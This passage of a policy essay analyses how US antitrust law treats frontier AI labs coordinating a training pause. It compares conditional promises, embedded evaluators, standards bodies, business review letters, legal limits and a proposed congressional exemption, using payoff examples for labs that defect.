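A lab can also announce that it will pause if its rivals do, much as Anthropic did in June. Prosecutors would struggle to call one such announcement a crime, but the legal risk arises when the rivals respond.

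In 1934 the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. He wanted them to make other cinemas charge a minimum price for films his chain had already shown. The distributors largely complied. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found a conspiracy, although the government had no direct evidence that the distributors had spoken to one another. It was enough that each distributor took part knowing that the others had received the same invitation. An essay that invites every frontier lab to slow down is somewhat like that letter, because each lab would know that the others had been invited too. But the case was civil, and the distributors had no safety reason for what they did.

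Whether a promise to pause could lead to an agreement with a rival depends on its wording. If OpenAI says it will stop training whenever its own model fails a cyberattack test, the promise doesn't depend on any rival. If it says it will hold back while nobody else is training a larger model, it is reacting to what rivals do, which is usually lawful. But if it promises to pause "if Google agrees to", it is asking Google to accept, and Google's acceptance could complete an agreement.

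A defector would have little to report beyond what the labs had already published, unless the labs had also talked privately. But customers can read the same posts, and the *Buist* plaintiffs built their case on them. Conditional promises somewhat reduce the gain from leaving, because a lab that resumes training releases all the others from their promises. This works only if the others can tell that it has resumed.

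### Outside evaluators who check each lab separately

Evaluators could supply that information. Amodei called employee-like access for them the "key step" in verifying any commitment about pace. They would check whether a lab was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. According to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November.

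Each lab could hire the same evaluator under its own contract, set its own limits, and let the evaluator publish whether the lab has kept to them. The labs would have made no promises to one another, so a plaintiff would have to prove a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a go-between that deals with each of them separately. Apple took that role in 2010, when it entered the e-book market and signed separate contracts with five large publishers. An appeals court later upheld a finding that Apple had organized a price-fixing conspiracy among them.

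Separate contracts help only if the labs have no common understanding behind them, and they help less if one lab's failed test requires the others to stop. The safest evaluator would share each lab's detailed results only with that lab and would never tell one lab about another's plans.

Quick detection also makes leaving less profitable. In the earlier example of an ordinary year, a lab that left the pause had a full year alone in front, worth 16, before the others responded. Suppose evaluators expose it after three months and the others resume training at once. It then earns at the rate of 16 for a quarter of the year and 6 for the rest, a total of 8.5. Leaving and reporting is now worth 62.5, compared with 70 before and 68 for staying, so the lab stays. On these figures the others can take up to about nine and a half months to respond. If a year alone in front is worth 60, they have to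 respond within about two months. (The calculation assumes that half the time in front is worth half as much, which would be wrong if a few weeks' lead could decide the race.)

This depends on evaluators who notice cheating and are willing to disclose it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that they would. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth of what the lab's staff earn to apply eventually for jobs there, while those on similar salaries would depend on the lab's own investors for their income. Karpf thinks the evaluators would more likely resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. If he is right, a lab that cheated might stay ahead for the full year after all.

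The evaluator would also hold records from every lab, so plaintiffs who got a suit past its early stages could subpoena them all from one place.

### Standards bodies

The labs could instead write shared safety rules through a standards organization that also admits customers, academics and smaller developers. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey thought this might deal with safety concerns under existing law.

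Courts usually judge technical standards under the rule of reason. A 2004 statute guarantees that treatment for standards organizations, and limits damages to actual losses for those that notify the authorities. The guarantee doesn't extend to the companies that take part, so the labs would still depend on ordinary case law.

That case law includes some abuses of safety standards. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of a company that made safety cutoffs for boilers sat on the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped arrange an official answer suggesting that a rival's cutoff was unsafe, and his company's sales staff used the answer against the rival. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable. An AI standards body run by the largest labs would face similar suspicion if only those labs could afford its tests.

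A standard that specifies which tests labs must run before release carries the least risk, particularly if each lab may do more. A standard that caps how fast models may improve is still a limit on output, even if a committee adopts it. Committees also produce many emails, which helped investigators in the vehicle recycling case.

A lab can easily leave a standard, since most are voluntary. It might lose a certificate, but that would hurt only if customers or insurers cared about it. Committees also often take years to write a standard, while the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, according to research Felstead cites.

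### Business review letters and general guidance

Companies unsure whether a plan is legal can ask the Antitrust Division whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Division's answer is called a business review letter. The Division answers only about conduct that has not yet begun, and it may decline to answer.

The Division issued such a letter in 2000, saying it did not intend to challenge a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute for energy companies to exchange information about cyber threats. A similar letter for joint testing of AI models would be a fairly natural extension, but a letter for a joint halt to training would go much further.

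A favorable letter removes most of the fear of prosecution. According to the Justice Department's regulation, the Division has never brought criminal charges after such a letter if the companies made a full and true disclosure when they requested it. A lab would gain almost nothing by seeking leniency for a plan the Division had already approved. Type A leniency would probably be unavailable anyway, because the Division would know about the plan from the other labs' request.

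The protection has precise limits:

- The letter states the Division's intentions on the day it is signed. In 2015 the Division declined to challenge a new patent policy at the IEEE, an engineering standards body. Five years later, under different leadership, it sent a second letter that criticized how people had used the first and urged the IEEE to consider changing the policy.
- It covers only what the companies disclosed. A private deal on release dates would remain a possible crime and a possible subject for leniency, and leaving it out of the request could also undermine the protection for the rest.
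- It doesn't bind state attorneys general, private plaintiffs or judges. Customers could sue the next morning.

The Division normally publishes the request along with its answer, so the labs would be giving those customers a description of the agreement. An unfavorable answer would be worse, because labs that went ahead after one could hardly tell a jury they had thought the plan lawful.

General guidance would spare companies from submitting their plans. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) proposes reviving them with explicit safe harbors for AI safety research, and notes that Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against withdrawing them. The agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance on February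 23, 2026, and several commenters asked them to protect AI safety work.

Even a friendly comment suggests that a pause would be hard to fit into such guidance. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, told the agencies that cooperation among AI companies can help competition. But the harms it said they should look for included restricting output and suppressing innovation, both of which a pause does deliberately. In November, antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety cooperation. Like a letter, guidance would leave states and private plaintiffs free to sue.

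Neither guidance nor a letter makes a lead in AI less valuable, so a lab could still have reason to resume training the day after it received a favorable letter.

### Limits required by law

If Congress limited how fast labs could improve their models, the labs would not need an agreement with each other, so they would have nothing to report and customers would have little to sue over.

A legal limit can also make leaving the pause less profitable, because the government can fine a lab that breaks it. In the example where a year alone in front is worth 60, leaving beats staying by 14 even with no antitrust penalties, so an expected fine above 14 would make staying the better choice. If regulators catch half of all violations, the fine itself has to exceed 28. Labs in an illegal agreement can't rely on such a fine, because no court would order a lab to pay it.

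The protection covers only what the law requires. If the law let labs train models up to a certain size and they agreed to stop at half that size, the agreement would be as risky as it is now. A deal to take turns launching their permitted models would be just as risky. An American limit also wouldn't stop a lab abroad from catching up, which is one reason Amodei wants talks with China too.

Several people who dislike an antitrust exemption prefer this route. One of the Chamber's experts argued that the major developers had already shown they lack the incentives to prevent harm, so the government should regulate AI in advance. According to AP, Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in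 September for a vote on their AI bill.

In June, Felstead called legislation the cleanest solution but also the least likely in the near term. There has been some progress since, mostly in proposals. At the end of November, Amodei was still offering only an "early outline" of a law. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. They do not include an antitrust waiver.

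### What an exemption would protect

An antitrust exemption would let labs agree on a slowdown that no law required. Felstead describes two existing statutes that Congress could build on. One of them, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason, and it can limit plaintiffs to recovering their actual losses. Because prosecutors charge only per se offenses, rule-of-reason treatment would nearly eliminate the risk of prosecution, and therefore the value of leniency. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, for a limited time and subject to review.

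The other model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks modeled an amendment to the annual defense bill on it, printed in the Congressional Record of July 13, 2026. The idea of an exemption predates Amodei's essay, which came two months after they filed the amendment.

The first part of the amendment would let companies exchange information and assistance about serious AI security risks. The second would let them do so to coordinate on delaying or limiting the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. They would first have to tell the Attorney General in writing which risk concerned them and what they planned to restrict, but this part does not require approval. The risks include AI that helps people build biological or nuclear weapons,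 AI that escapes human control, and AI that improves itself in ways likely to lead to either, but a pause to protect jobs would not qualify.

To rely on the exemption, a lab would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing such a risk, with at most an insubstantial part of the exchange serving any other purpose. Plaintiffs would surely quote Amodei's remark that coordination would let companies slow down without sacrificing commercial advantage. Labs might win in the end, but a judge might not dismiss the case before plaintiffs had seen their internal messages.

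Read literally, the second part protects the exchange of information and assistance for coordinating a delay, so a plaintiff could argue that it covers the talks but not the delay itself. The notice requirement suggests that the senators meant to cover both. The amendment states that the first part doesn't permit price-fixing, market division or boycotts, but it has no such statement about the second part, so judges would have to use the exclusive-purpose test to stop labs from hiding such deals inside a coordinated delay.

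State law would be less of a problem under the amendment than with a business review letter, because the amendment uses the 2015 Act's definition of antitrust law, which includes state antitrust laws to the extent that they are consistent with the federal ones. The amendment would not affect European law.

Leniency would still apply to anything outside the exemption. Suppose four labs notify the Attorney General of a six-month training pause, and privately agree not to cut subscription prices until it ends. The pause is exempt, but the price agreement is a crime. Because the Division hasn't heard about it, the first lab to report it could qualify for Type A leniency. This might be a good result, since the threat of a report would discourage the labs from adding a cartel to the pause and wouldn't affect labs that only paused. But a lab that reported the price agreement might still destroy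 the trust the pause depended on.

An exemption would make staying in the pause more attractive, but on the earlier figures it would not keep in a lab that values a year alone in the lead at 60. Combining the exemption with evaluators could keep even that lab in, provided the other labs responded to cheating within about nine months. Without the exemption, they would have to respond within about two months.

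### How the request for an exemption fared in 2026

In September Amodei asked for something that sounds smaller than the Schiff-Banks amendment. He wanted the government to mediate discussions between the labs "or at least enable" them, and to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as AP quotes him. In a waiver, officials can promise not to bring cases themselves, much as they do in a business review letter, but only Congress can take away customers' right to sue. The request seems to have grown since then, or at least others came to understand it as larger. Law360 reported that by October the companies were seeking a "broad exemption" that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

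No AI exemption is known to have come closer to becoming law than the one proposed for the defense bill. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The headline describes it only as sought, which suggests that it had run into trouble by September. The amendment that Schiff and Banks filed in July was one of 108 that senators submitted that day, and filing one doesn't guarantee a vote. The bill was still unfinished in mid-October. The full House had passed one version and the Senate Armed Services Committee another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). It is unclear whether the final law will contain any exemption for AI.

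The political reception was mostly hostile. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reports that two Senate Republicans spoke against an exemption on September 15. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao called it a ruse. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but still thinks his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic.

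Critics reasonably suspect that a pause could protect the position of the companies asking for permission to slow down together, since those companies lead the market. But the text senators filed has safeguards against this, including notice to the Attorney General and a burden of proof on the labs. The critics' objections are stronger against a broad exemption than against one for safety talks alone.

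The U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey in November collected calmer opinions from experts across the political spectrum. The Chamber, a business lobby, published their answers without names or a count, so the results show a range of views but can't support percentages. Among the experts who preferred guidance to an exemption, one feared that any statute would be incoherent, and another that it would soon be out of date. Agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can change a statute.

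Some experts doubted that the agencies would do much better. One who recommended business review letters wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better", and another asked for "prompt (!)" replies. At least one was open to an exemption, arguing that explicit coordination without one risked a slippery slope. Guidance would reassure labs that want to test models together, but it would do less for labs that want to pause together, because their greatest legal risk is probably private lawsuits, which guidance can't prevent.

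### The arrangements compared

The first row of the table describes a secret agreement to cap computing power, as a baseline for the others.

| Arrangement | Risk of prosecution | Evidence a defector could hand over | Gain from leaving | Exposure to private suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secret joint cap | Highest | The terms, private messages and monitoring records | A lead until the others notice | Treble damages |
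| Slowing down alone | Almost none | None | No agreement to leave, and the lab can resume at any time | Low |
| Public promises that depend on rivals | Low | Little, unless the labs also talked privately | Smaller if rivals notice quickly | Moderate, as in *Buist* |
| Separate contracts with an evaluator | Low if nothing links the contracts | Any sign of a common plan | Smaller if the evaluator exposes cheating early | Moderate |
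| Standards body | Low for minimum tests, higher for a cap on speed | Committee emails and private side deals | Almost unchanged, apart from a lost certificate | Moderate |
| Business review letter | Very low for what the labs disclosed | Undisclosed terms | Unchanged | Unchanged, and the published request may help plaintiffs |
| Limits required by law | None for obeying the law | Agreements that go beyond the law | Reduced by the expected fine | Very low for obeying the law |
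| Statutory exemption | None within its terms | Side agreements outside its terms | Unchanged, though staying becomes safer | Low within its terms, but the labs may have to prove their purpose |
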